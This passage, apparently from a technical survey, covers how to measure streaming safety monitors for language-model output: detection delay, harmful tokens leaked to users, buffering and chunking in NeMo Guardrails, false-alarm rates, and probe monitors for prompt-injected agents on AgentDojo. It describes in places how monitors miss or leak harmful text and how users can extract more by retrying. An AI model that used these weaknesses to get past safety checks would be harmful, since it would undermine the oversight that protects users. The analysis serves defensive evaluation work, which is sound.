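A response that ends without an alarm counts in n_d up to its last token and then drops out. For example, suppose response 4 had ended after 5 harmful tokens. A fires on one of the four responses at the 4th harmful token, so S(4) = 3/4. Response 4 drops out after the 5th, leaving two responses. A fires on one of them at the 6th token, which gives S(6) = 3/8, and on the other at the 8th, so the curve reaches S(8) = 0 even though A missed one of the four responses.

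Whether that is acceptable depends on why the response ended. If the tester cut it off at a token limit, the harmful text would have continued and A might still have caught it. The estimate treats the cut-off response like the longer ones, which is reasonable if both kinds are equally easy for A to catch. But if the model finished its answer, no later alarm is possible and the user has received all of the harmful text. The right curve for finished responses is 1 − R(d), which levels off at the miss rate. The area under this curve from 0 to C is the mean delay with a cap of C, so publishing the whole curve lets readers choose their own cap.

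Recall at a few fixed delays is probably the best default. It needs no assumption about what would have happened after a response ended, and a monitor cannot improve it by missing the hard cases. Some scores combine delay and misses into one number, which again requires someone to choose how heavily to penalize a miss.

### StreamGuard's timing results

Kavumba and colleagues report misses as a separate category. They ran StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on response_loc and required two unsafe predictions in a row for an alarm. The last column below is calculated from their figures. "Strict" means the monitor treats controversial text as unsafe.

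| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | On time, among responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B-strict | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 97.7% |
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-strict | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 97.1% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 97.6% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |

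StreamGuard is on time more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every size. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, it was on time in about 22 more of the 813 responses and missed about 24 fewer. On a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%, so StreamGuard's advantage did not come with more false alarms on that set.

However, the advantage comes almost entirely from catching more responses. Among the responses that each 8-billion-parameter monitor caught, 97.4% of StreamGuard's alarms and 97.6% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's were on time. These results are good evidence that StreamGuard misses less, but hardly any evidence that it reacts sooner. It may well react sooner within the marked sentence, since its training rewards early warning, but this measure counts all alarms up to the end of the sentence equally. It also doesn't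 distinguish an alarm one token after the sentence from one 300 tokens later.

The measure does respond when a monitor is clearly slower. In one variant of StreamGuard, the training target for each prefix was the lowest harm score among the sampled continuations instead of the average. That target is high only if every sampled continuation is harmful, so the monitor learns to wait. Late alarms rose from 2.5% to 9.0%, and misses from 4.9% to 8.6%.

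Kavumba and colleagues also report an F1 of 97.5 for StreamGuard 8B on this set and 95.9 for its rival. These figures add nothing to recall. Every response in the set is harmful, so no flag can be a false alarm and precision is always 100%. Writing R for recall, F1 then reduces to

F1 = 2 × 1 × R / (1 + R) = 2R / (1 + R).

StreamGuard's recall of 95.1% gives an F1 of 2 × 0.951 / 1.951 = 0.975, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's recall of 92.1% gives 0.959. The formula also narrows the gap between the monitors, from 3.0 points in recall to 1.6 points in F1.

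### Alarms before the onset

Most of these measures count an early alarm as a success. If R(d) includes alarms with a delay of zero or less, the always-firing monitor from the previous section has a recall of 100% at every d. Reporting the share of early alarms separately exposes such a monitor, but this works only in a replay evaluation, where the tester feeds stored responses to the monitor one token at a time. The stored text continues past the alarm, so the tester can see where the harm begins.

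Training can easily produce a monitor that fires too early. *HaloGuard 2.0* first trained its guard on a set in which only 2.2% of the harmful responses had any harmless text before the harm. The guard learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. When tested on pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Such a guard can have an excellent delay on the harmful answers because it fires at or near the first token, but it also fires that early on the harmless ones.

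Pairs like these provide the comparison that the 300 harmful responses in *NExT-Guard*'s timing study could not. If a monitor fires before the onset of the harmful answer and stays silent on the harmless one, it has probably detected a real warning sign in the text. If it fires at the same point in both, it is reacting to the prompt or to a shared opening. Both answers have to come from the same model, since otherwise the monitor may tell them apart by style. In an early attempt, the HaloGuard developers used answers from different models. The share of pairs handled correctly rose to 88%, but F1 on six ordinary benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this discrepancy to the difference in style.

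For ToRA, Zibakhsh and colleagues found that the median highest score was 0.002 before the harmful span and 0.984 after its onset, so the monitor usually gives low scores until the harm begins. This is reassuring, although few responses in response_loc have any text before the marked sentence.

### Tokens of different sizes

Tokenizers split text differently, so a delay in tokens means little unless the tester names the tokenizer. *HaloGuard 2.0* stores the onset as a character position and converts it to a token afterwards. If the onset falls in the middle of a token, that whole token counts as harmful. A tester who also stored the alarm as a character position could convert both positions to tokens with a single reference tokenizer.

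When Kavumba and colleagues put every monitor on the Qwen scale, they skip any step that ends partway through a character, since one character can span several tokens. They call the procedure slightly conservative for monitors with other tokenizers. The effect should be small for English prose, but it could matter for a monitor with a median delay of 5 tokens.

### Means, medians and the slowest alarms

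Alarm times are usually skewed, with many quick alarms and a few very slow ones. In the results of Li, Sheng and colleagues, the mean alarm comes 18% of the way through the response and the median about 10%. The median describes a typical harmful response, while the mean is more useful for estimating how much text the generator writes in total before the alarms.

A mean detection position that leaves out misses can be badly misleading. On WildGuardTest, Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard built for complete responses, flagged 64% of the harmful responses in the first sentence, compared with 23% for GPT-5.5. Yet the mean first detection sentence was almost the same for both, at 8.25 for the Qwen guard and 8.22 for GPT-5.5. A few very late catches must be pulling the Qwen guard's mean up, and that mean would have been lower if the guard had missed those responses altogether.

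An operator may care most about the slowest alarms, because a user could receive a complete set of harmful instructions before they sound. Upper percentiles of the delay describe these cases. The 90th percentile is the number of tokens within which the monitor catches 90% of all harmful responses, and it exists only if the monitor catches that many. On response_loc, StreamGuard 8B has a 95th percentile because it caught 95.1% of harmful responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict has none because it caught 92.1%. Higher percentiles also need large test sets, since the slowest 1% of 813 responses is only about eight.

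## Counting the harmful tokens that reach the user

Leaked harmful tokens are the harmful tokens that appear on the user's screen before the monitor stops the response. Their number depends on the detection delay, which ends at the alarm, and on when the service displays each token. If the monitor never fires, every harmful token in the response leaks.

In the simplest case, the service displays each token as soon as the generator writes it and the monitor scores it instantly, so a response with a delay of 4 tokens leaks 4 tokens. At a threshold of 0.75, the mean leakage in the earlier example is 49.5 tokens per harmful response for monitor A and 90 for monitor B. Both means include all 180 harmful tokens of response 4, which both monitors miss.

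These values equal the mean delays from the previous section when a miss counts as the remaining length of the response. Counting a miss this way was only a convention for delay, but it measures actual leakage, because the user received those 180 tokens.

The missed response adds 180/4 = 45 tokens to both means, and the three responses that the monitors catch add 4.5 for A and 45 for B. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 lets both monitors catch response 4 and reduces the means to 7 and 70, but it also causes a false alarm on the harmless response that scores 0.70. The mean alone doesn't show how much of the leak comes from slow alarms and how much from misses. Reporting the two parts separately is better, because a faster monitor reduces only the leak from slow alarms.

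### Shares and rates

Mean leakage depends on how long the harmful responses are. One way to adjust for this is to divide by the number of harmful tokens the model would have produced with no monitor. If response i contains Hᵢ harmful tokens and leaks Lᵢ of them, then

share leaked = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_n) / (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_n).

In the example, this share is 198/720 = 27.5% for A and 360/720 = 50% for B. A tester could instead calculate the share for each response and average them, but the result can be very different. Suppose a monitor leaks all 20 harmful tokens in one response and 49 of the 980 in another. The pooled share is 69/1,000, or 6.9%, but the average of the two shares, 100% and 5%, is 52.5%. The pooled share measures how much of the harmful text reaches the user, while the average gives each harmful response equal weight.

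An operator may also want to know how much harmful text the whole service lets through. If p is the share of responses that would be harmful with no monitor, then

leakage per thousand responses served = 1,000 × p × mean leakage.

If one response in 500 is harmful, A leaks 99 harmful tokens per thousand responses and B leaks 180. The base rate p multiplies both figures, so it can't change which monitor leaks less. Knowing p helps operators weigh leakage against false alarms, which they can also count per thousand responses. But p is hard to estimate, because the harmful responses that a monitor misses don't show up in its logs. The formula also assumes that the harmful responses in the test set resemble those in real traffic. If they don't, the tester needs a separate base rate and mean leakage for each type of harm.

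### From the alarm to the screen

Real monitors take time to compute a score, and many services hold some text back. To measure leakage, a tester has to record when the generator writes a token, when the monitor's score for it is ready, when the rule raises the alarm, and when the token appears on the screen. A harmful token leaks if it appears before the alarm takes effect.

Suppose the generator writes a token every 20 milliseconds, and the monitor runs on another server, so each score arrives 50 ms after its token. On harmful response 1, A's score jumps at token 24, which the generator writes at 480 ms. The score arrives at 530 ms and the software halts the response. By then tokens 25 and 26 are on the screen, so the user has seen 6 harmful tokens although the delay is 4. If the alarm rule needs two high scores in a row, the alarm comes only when token 25's score arrives at 550 ms. Token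 27 appears before that, so the leak grows to 7.

Kavumba and colleagues give a formula for the extra tokens. If the generator takes g milliseconds per token and a decision takes r, the number of tokens displayed after the one that triggers the alarm is about

ℓ = max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example, r/g is 2.5 and ℓ is 2. They measured 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision for their own guards, and 9.8 ms per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator. Every guard decided before the next token was due, so ℓ was 0. The margin was thin for their largest guard, which used 97% of the time available, and these are averages, so some individual decisions may well come too late. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which takes 99.2 ms per token, no guard used more than 10% of the time.

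Harmful tokens can leak even when ℓ is 0, because the token that triggered the alarm is already on the screen, along with any harmful tokens before it.

The formula also assumes that the guard keeps up with the generator. If the guard takes 16 ms per token, the generator takes 10 ms, and the guard scores one token at a time, a queue builds up. The guard finishes token 24 at 394 ms, when the generator has already written token 39, which is 15 extra tokens instead of the 1 the formula gives. A guard can avoid the queue by scoring all the waiting tokens in one pass. Otherwise the service has to hold text back, and as Kavumba and colleagues note, the user then sees new tokens at roughly the guard's speed.

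Many monitors do not score every token. If a monitor runs only once every k tokens, alarms come (k − 1)/2 tokens later on average, because an alarm due between two checks is delayed until the next one. With a check every 8 tokens, A's alarms at tokens 24, 26 and 28 move to 24, 32 and 32 if the scores stay high. Its mean leakage rises from 49.5 to 52 tokens, and B's rises from 90 to 92.

A waiting buffer works in the opposite direction. The service always holds back the b newest tokens, and deletes them if the alarm sounds. For a response that stays harmful from the onset to the end, these pieces combine into

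L = min(H, max(0, D + w + ℓ − b)),

where D is the delay, w is the wait for the next check in tokens, and H is the number of harmful tokens. If the monitor misses the response, L = H whatever the buffer, because the service eventually releases everything. If harmless passages follow the onset, as in the FineHarm response that ends with an omelette recipe, the tester has to count the harmful tokens among those displayed.

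With a buffer of 10 tokens and no other lag, A leaks nothing from the responses it catches, and B leaks 30, 50 and 70 tokens. Counting misses as well, the mean leak is 45 tokens for A and 82.5 for B. The table shows the effect of longer buffers and how long each one delays the first visible token at the two generator speeds that Kavumba and colleagues measured.

| Buffer | Mean leakage of A | Mean leakage of B | Added wait, 8B generator | Added wait, 70B generator |
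|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 tokens | 45 | 82.5 | 0.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 50 tokens | 45 | 55 | 0.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 80 tokens | 45 | 45 | 0.8 s | 7.9 s |

With an 80-token buffer, B leaks no more than A. A slow monitor can be as safe as a fast one if users are willing to wait, but an 8-second wait is too long for most chat services. Production systems generate text faster than this test setup, which would shorten all the waits. No buffer reduces either monitor's leak below 45 tokens, because that amount comes from the missed response.

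### Holding back one sentence

The monitor from *SentGuard* buffers tokens until it reaches a punctuation mark, instead of buffering a fixed number, and then sends the whole response so far to the guard. It displays the new chunk only if the guard approves. During this check, the generator writes the next chunk, which stays hidden. If the guard flags the first chunk that contains harm, no harmful tokens reach the user, even though the generator has already written that chunk and perhaps part of the next.

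Yu and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much delay this arrangement adds. They replayed responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 ms for each call to the guard, and compared three ways to schedule the calls. A single check on the finished response adds 36 ms. If the generator stops after every chunk and waits for the result, the 16 calls add 16 × 36 = 576 ms. If it keeps generating during the checks, the calls add only 36 ms at any speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 160 tokens a second, a chunk of 10 tokens takes 62.5 ms to generate, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready and only the last check adds delay. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 ms, slightly less than a check, and the added delay rises to 102.5 ms.

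These figures measure how much later the response ends. They exclude the wait for the first words, the delay users are most likely to notice. At 20 tokens a second, the first chunk takes 500 ms to write and 36 ms to check, whereas an unbuffered service would show its first token after 50 ms. The simulation also seems to treat all chunks as equally long. The splitting rule cuts at commas, so an opening like "However," would be a chunk of about two tokens, which leaves only 12.5 ms for a check at 160 tokens a second. Real delays at high speeds are probably somewhat longer than the simulated ones, though still far below 576 ms.

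### Chunks in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA toolkit for adding safety checks, called rails, to applications built on language models. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit collects a response in chunks of 200 tokens by default and checks each chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one. A setting called stream_first determines whether the user receives a chunk before or after the check. By default, the user receives it before the check, and the documentation warns that the user will already have any content the rail then blocks.

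The effect on leakage is large. Suppose that monitors A and B serve as the rail and block a chunk if any score in it reaches 0.75. The 200-token responses from the example would then leak as follows:

| Chunk size | When the user receives a chunk | Mean leakage of A | Mean leakage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | before the check | 180 | 180 |
| 200 tokens | after the check | 45 | 45 |
| 50 tokens | before the check | 67.5 | 105 |
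| 50 tokens | after the check | 45 | 67.5 |

With the default settings, each response fits into one chunk and the user receives all of it before the check starts. A and B both leak every harmful token, so A's speed makes no difference. With chunks of 50 tokens, B leaks as little as A does if the service holds B's chunks back and releases A's immediately. The operator's choice of settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of monitor. The table assumes that smaller chunks don't make the monitor less accurate. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a blog post about the same feature, cautions that chunks of 128 tokens risk missing violations that span two chunks, and that 200 to 256 tokens give the checks better context.

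NVIDIA describes the default in two conflicting ways. In the blog post, each token goes to the user as the model generates it, while a copy accumulates for the check. In the documentation, the toolkit waits until the chunk is full, sends it to the user and then runs the check. At 20 ms per token, a chunk of 200 tokens takes 4 seconds to fill. If the documentation is right, the user waits those 4 seconds under either setting, and releasing text before the check saves only the time the check takes. If the blog post is right, the default avoids that wait, but tokens also keep appearing during the check, so a 300 ms check would let through about 14 more. To measure the leakage, an operator would have to record when tokens reach the client.

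When a rail blocks a chunk, the toolkit sends an error message and, according to the blog post, the application decides what to do next. The application could erase the displayed text. That shortens how long the text is visible, but the user may already have read or copied it.

### Withheld tokens and saved tokens

Some papers count the text that a monitor blocks instead of the text that reaches the user. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a probe that tries to predict harm before it appears, reports "withheld answer tokens", which are the tokens the user would have seen if the monitor had not fired.

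The test used 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 584 from SocialHarmBench. A system prompt told the models to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers, and the answers stopped at 128 tokens. On the HarmBench requests, with Qwen3-8B as the generator, *AERIC*'s monitor withheld an average of 32.5 tokens per answer, compared with 4.3 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. *AERIC*'s monitor fired within the first 64 tokens on 64% of the answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream did so on 11%.

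If a response is harmful from the onset to the end and the alarm comes after the onset, the withheld and leaked tokens add up to the number of harmful tokens. In the example, A withholds 130.5 tokens per response and leaks 49.5, for a total of 180. This relationship does not hold when some of the text is harmless. Suppose a fifth response is a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens, and B stops it at token 10 because of a false alarm. B withholds 990 more tokens, which raises its mean from 90 to 270. This puts B far ahead of A on this measure, because A lets the answer finish and its mean falls from 130.5 to 104.4.

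This concern applies to *AERIC*'s results because nobody labelled the generated answers as harmful or harmless. A harmful request can still get a useless or harmless answer, and stopping that answer counts as much as stopping dangerous instructions. The monitors also ran under different conditions, since *AERIC*'s threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in a separate calibration set, while the other guards kept their default decisions. The results show that *AERIC*'s monitor stops answers to harmful requests much sooner and more often than the other guards, but not how much harmful text it kept from users.

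Counting the tokens that the generator no longer has to write has the same problem. The savings that Yu and colleagues report seem to depend more on the length of the responses than on the speed of the monitor. The count is a good measure of saved computation, which is the same whether or not the unwritten text was harmful.

### Exposure in streaming video

A closer relative of leakage comes from video. Some generators now produce a clip in short chunks and show each one immediately, so a check on the finished clip comes too late. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, measure the harmful frames that a viewer sees before the guard stops the clip. They call this exposure:

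E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_(τ−1).

Here ν is the first harmful chunk, τ is the chunk at which the guard stops the clip, and h_t is the number of harmful frames in chunk t. The sum ends at τ − 1 because the viewer never sees the chunk that triggers the stop. If the guard stops the clip at or before the first harmful chunk, E is zero. If it never stops the clip, the sum runs to the end.

The main test used 599 clips of 81 frames, 374 of them from unsafe prompts. With no defence, the unsafe prompts produced 46.25 harmful frames per clip, or nearly 3 seconds of video. A large video model that checked every chunk reduced this to 0.91. When a lightweight probe chose which chunks the large model checked, 2.35 harmful frames remained, with about a fifteenth as much checking of harmless clips. Checking randomly chosen chunks with similar compute left 37.20. The service holds a chunk back only while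 the large model examines it, which adds 0.14 seconds per clip. A text service could similarly hold tokens back only when a lightweight monitor's score starts to rise.

Cao and colleagues also report that 89.6% of unsafe prompts led to no exposure when the large model checked every chunk, and 81.0% with the probe. This measure is useful for text as well, since one long miss can't dominate it. With a 10-token buffer, A has zero leakage on three of the four harmful responses and B on none. But the share should be compared with the share without a defence. In the video test, that was 21.9%, because the generator produced nothing that the automatic labels marked as harmful for those prompts. Leaving them out of the average would raise the undefended figure from 46.25 frames to about 59.

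The choice of what to count after the onset matters less. Cao and colleagues count only the frames marked as harmful. Counting every frame after the onset raises the total for the undefended clips by 15.7%, but it needs only one label per clip, the position of the onset. The gap could be much wider in text. FineHarm's grammar rule marks only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, so a leaked sentence counts for far fewer tokens than if every word after the onset counted.

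Absolute exposure also depends heavily on who or what does the labelling. When Cao and colleagues replaced their automatic labels with those of an unrelated guard model, the exposure left by the probe and the large model together fell from 2.35 frames to 0.66. With a stricter setting of that guard model, it rose to 9.85. Probe-guided checks left far less exposure than random ones in each case, and also on 70 clips labelled by people (3.1 frames against 39.1). A comparison between two monitors is therefore more trustworthy than either monitor's leakage figure alone, as long as both are measured with the same labels.

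The tester should also run both monitors on the same output, so that neither gets easier responses. Cao and colleagues give each clip its own fixed random seed, so a clip that the guard stops is identical to the undefended clip up to that point. One undefended run is then enough to calculate the exposure for any guard at any threshold. *AERIC* does the same by having the generator always pick its most probable token and running all the guards on the same stored answers. This method, called replay evaluation, works only for monitors that stop the output. If an intervention changes what the generator writes next, the tester has to generate the rest again.

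Replaying a single response also leaves out what users do after a stop. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues simulated an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same prompt until a clip gets through. Exposure totaled 8.28 frames over all attempts, compared with 2.53 for a single attempt. Chat users can also ask again and collect a little more text each time, so leakage per request probably understates how much harmful text determined users obtain.

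### Whether a token count measures harm

Leakage counts every harmful token equally, although some do far more damage than others. Fifty tokens that introduce a set of instructions and list ordinary household tools might do less harm than a single token that gives the quantity needed to make the instructions work or completes someone's home address.

How much this distorts a comparison depends on the position of the decisive token, the one that makes a harmful response usable. Suppose each harmful response in the example contains one such token and the service displays tokens immediately. The table shows how many of the four responses leak their decisive token.

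| Position of the decisive token, counted from the onset | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 30th | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 70th | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 150th | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

If the decisive token comes very early or very late, the two monitors do equally well, even though A is faster. If it is the 30th harmful token, B lets through four times as many usable responses as A, although B's mean leakage is less than twice A's. A buffer of 10 tokens changes the first row, because A then leaks the 3rd harmful token only in the response it misses, while B still leaks it in all four.

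Two of the papers collected ratings that could help weight the tokens. Yu and colleagues label each partial response in StreamSafe with a risk level, which reflects how strong the evidence of harm is so far. Cao and colleagues had 50 people judge sample chunks of video, partly on how severe the harm was. The raters agreed fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.741, where 1 is perfect agreement. But neither paper uses these ratings in its measures of timing or exposure. Neither *AERIC* nor Kavumba and colleagues weight tokens by severity, and none of the four papers tests whether a person could use the text that leaked.

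The simplest weighted measure would give each harmful token a weight and add up the weights of those displayed. This may be adequate for abuse or hate speech, where each sentence is harmful by itself. It suits instructions less well, because the early steps may be worthless without the last one, so it makes more sense to rate the displayed instructions as a whole. A tester could cut each stored response where the monitor stopped it, then have experts judge whether the text before the cut would help someone carry out the task. The experts would also need to see what the user could have found without the model, since a leak of common knowledge adds little.

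StreamSafe's risk levels already apply to partial responses, so they would be a cheap substitute for expert ratings, but they reflect how strong the evidence of harm is rather than how much the text helps the user. A response that opens by agreeing to explain a crime is plainly unsafe, even though the user has learned nothing yet. An expert who finds a leaked passage useless might also underestimate the risk, because the user could paste it into a less protected model and ask for the rest.

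## False alarms per response and per conversation

Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it fire sooner and miss less, so fewer harmful tokens leak, but it also makes the monitor stop more harmless responses. An operator therefore sets a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. The effect of a 1% budget depends on the unit. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of one another, will interrupt about 99% of harmless 500-token responses. Most users will rarely notice false alarms if the monitor wrongly interrupts only 1% of conversations.

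### How small chances add up

Suppose a monitor makes n decisions on harmless text, and each has a probability p of raising a false alarm. If the decisions are independent, the monitor stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.1% per token, a 500-token response has a 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, chance of at least one false alarm. The same formula works for responses in a conversation. If the monitor raises an alarm at some point in 2% of harmless responses (its streaming false-positive rate), a conversation of ten responses has an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

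An operator who wants to interrupt no more than 1% of harmless ten-response conversations needs a monitor that raises false alarms on at most about 0.1% of responses. If each response has 500 tokens, that is about two false alarms per million tokens.

Real decisions are not independent, but the probability still has limits. As Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out, it must satisfy

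p ≤ probability of at least one false alarm ≤ min(1, np).

The probability equals p if each conversation has false alarms on either all of its responses or none. It equals np if no conversation has more than one false alarm. The table shows how this range widens as conversations get longer.

| Responses in the conversation | 2% per response, independent | 2% per response, any dependence | 0.1% per response, independent |
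|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2% to 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2% to 20% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 2% to 40% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 2% to 100% | 4.9% |

For the 500-token response, the false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, so a token-level rate barely narrows down how many responses the monitor will interrupt. The upper limit is still useful for setting a false-alarm budget. If each of the ten responses in a conversation has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate for the conversation can't exceed 1%, regardless of how the false alarms depend on one another.

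### Why false alarms cluster

A monitor computes its scores at tokens 100 and 101 from almost the same text, so neighbouring scores tend to be similar. If a harmless response describes how a poison affects the body, the score may stay high for a whole paragraph.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 harmless responses of 500 tokens each and wrongly flags 500 of the 500,000 tokens, or 0.1%. If the flagged tokens are scattered at random, about 393 responses contain at least one. If they come in runs of 25, there are only 20 runs, so at most 20 responses contain one. The token-level false-positive rate is the same in both cases, but the streaming false-positive rate is about 39% in the first and at most 2% in the second. A tester therefore has to measure the streaming rate directly, by replaying whole responses and counting those with any alarm.

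Responses within a conversation are correlated too, because people tend to stay on one subject. Suppose one conversation in ten is about a sensitive but legitimate subject, such as treating overdoses, and each response in it has a 20% chance of a false alarm, while the other conversations have none. The average is still 2% per response, as in the table, but the monitor interrupts only 8.9% of ten-response conversations, compared with 18.3% if responses were independent. However, it interrupts 89% of the conversations about overdoses. Correlation lowers the share of conversations interrupted by concentrating the false alarms on fewer users, and an operator who looks only at the average won't notice this concentration.

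### Longer conversations and the choice of unit

With a fixed threshold, the chance that a conversation contains a false alarm can only grow as it continues, because the highest score so far never falls. Scores may also change as the text gets longer. For example, a guard that reads the whole conversation still has an early sensitive passage in its input twenty responses later. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) lists the possibility that scores depend systematically on position as a limitation of using one threshold throughout.

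Differences in conversation length can also distort a test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports that in CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn attacks, every conversation with a gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. A classifier that only counts turns gets a perfect AUROC on this set. The comparison conversations also give a monitor a third as many chances to raise a false alarm, so the measured false-alarm rate will understate the rate in longer chats. Every conversation in the paper's own benchmark has eight user turns.

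The best unit for counting false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If it only cuts off one response and the user can carry on, counting per response is reasonable. If it ends the conversation or sends it to a human reviewer, this happens once per conversation, so the operator should set the limit per conversation. Mishra and colleagues count by conversation, and one method they suggest for choosing the threshold is to minimize the expected time to detection while keeping the share of harmless conversations flagged below a limit. Two monitors with the same false alarm rate per response can flag different shares of harmless conversations, since one may spread its false alarms over many conversations while the other repeats them in a few.

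### The AgentDojo audit

The most detailed evidence on the choice of unit comes from Gao, who audited probes that monitor agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools). The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data a tool returns. After an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read this data, a probe used the model's hidden states to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. The probe gave one score per attempt, before the agent acted.

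The alarm unit was a case, meaning one task with one planted attack, which the agent attempted ten times. Gao chose this unit to represent a system that retries tasks. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any attempt in which the agent ignored the attack, and as a detection if it flags any attempt in which the agent obeyed. In symbols, the monitor's false-alarm rate at threshold t is

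R₀(t) = probability that the highest score among a case's safe attempts exceeds t,

and its detection rate R₁(t) is the same probability for the unsafe attempts. Some cases include both kinds of attempt and count towards both rates. The test had 82 usable cases. In 75 of them at least one attempt was safe, in 38 at least one was unsafe, and 31 had both.

Gao set each threshold on 100 separate harmless cases, aiming for false-alarm rates of at most 5% and 10%, and then ran the test once without further changes:

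| What the monitor reads | False alarms, 5% setting | Detections, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detections, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text and forecasts by a larger model | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Both of the above | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Hidden states averaged over the whole request | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

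The monitor in the last row had the highest AUROC, 0.92 over individual attempts, yet at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases. This can happen if, for example, 8% of harmless attempts score higher than every harmful one and the other 92% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless attempts must lie within the scores of that top 8%, above every harmful attempt. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless attempts, while the threshold for a strict false-alarm budget depends only on the few highest-scoring harmless ones. Counting by case makes the budget harder to meet, because one high score among a case's safe attempts is enough for a false alarm.

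At the 10% setting, the other three monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the harmless cases. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a monitor would raise 14 or more false alarms on 75 cases only about 0.17% of the time. The two sets contained different user tasks, and thresholds chosen on the calibration tasks evidently did not suit the test tasks. An operator who calibrates a monitor on last month's conversations also risks more false alarms than expected when users start asking about something new.

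At the 5% setting, both false alarms by the text-based monitor came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack. They made up 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of harmless Slack cases, although two false alarms are too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and got 38, so the audit formally labels its own test as having insufficient support. The shortfall hardly affects the result at the 5% setting. If the best-ranked monitor detected 10% of unsafe cases, it would have had only a 1.8% chance of missing all 38. The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, since it covered one attack, one agent model, one layer of that model and four groups of tasks, some with very few cases.

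The results also depend heavily on whether the unit is a single attempt or all ten attempts at a case. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted. When Gao kept a different single attempt, the monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt chosen. Part of this spread must come from the small samples. None of these figures describes a monitor that stops the agent at its first alarm, since that would prevent the later attempts. They also don't directly measure how false alarms accumulate over tokens, because each attempt has only one score.

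Gao does not conclude that probes are useless. On two other tasks, spotting high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, monitors that combined hidden states with text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the 5% setting, they detected 64% and 72% of positive cases, 26 and 11 percentage points more than the text-based monitors, and kept false alarms below 3%. These gains are useful, but an operator who saw only the AUROCs would probably expect the monitors to catch far more.

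### How many harmless examples a limit needs

A tester who wants to guarantee a false-alarm limit needs a minimum number of harmless examples. Suppose the limit is 5%, and let c be the score that exactly 5% of harmless units exceed. The tester sets the threshold at the highest score found in m independent harmless units, and the monitor fires only on scores above it. The true false-alarm rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below c. This requires all m units to score below c, which has probability 0.95^m.

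For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%. In general, for a limit α and an accepted risk δ that the limit is wrong, the condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm limit | Harmless units needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the example from the first section, monitors A and B raised no false alarms on four harmless responses at a threshold of 0.75. This is almost no evidence that their false alarm rates are low, because a monitor that wrongly flags 50% of harmless responses would also flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

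The units counted must be independent and of the same kind as the limit. Checking a limit of 1% of conversations requires 299 harmless conversations. A sample of 299 responses from 30 conversations is not enough, because false alarms tend to cluster within conversations. Likewise, the 500,000 tokens in the clustering example count as only 1,000 responses.

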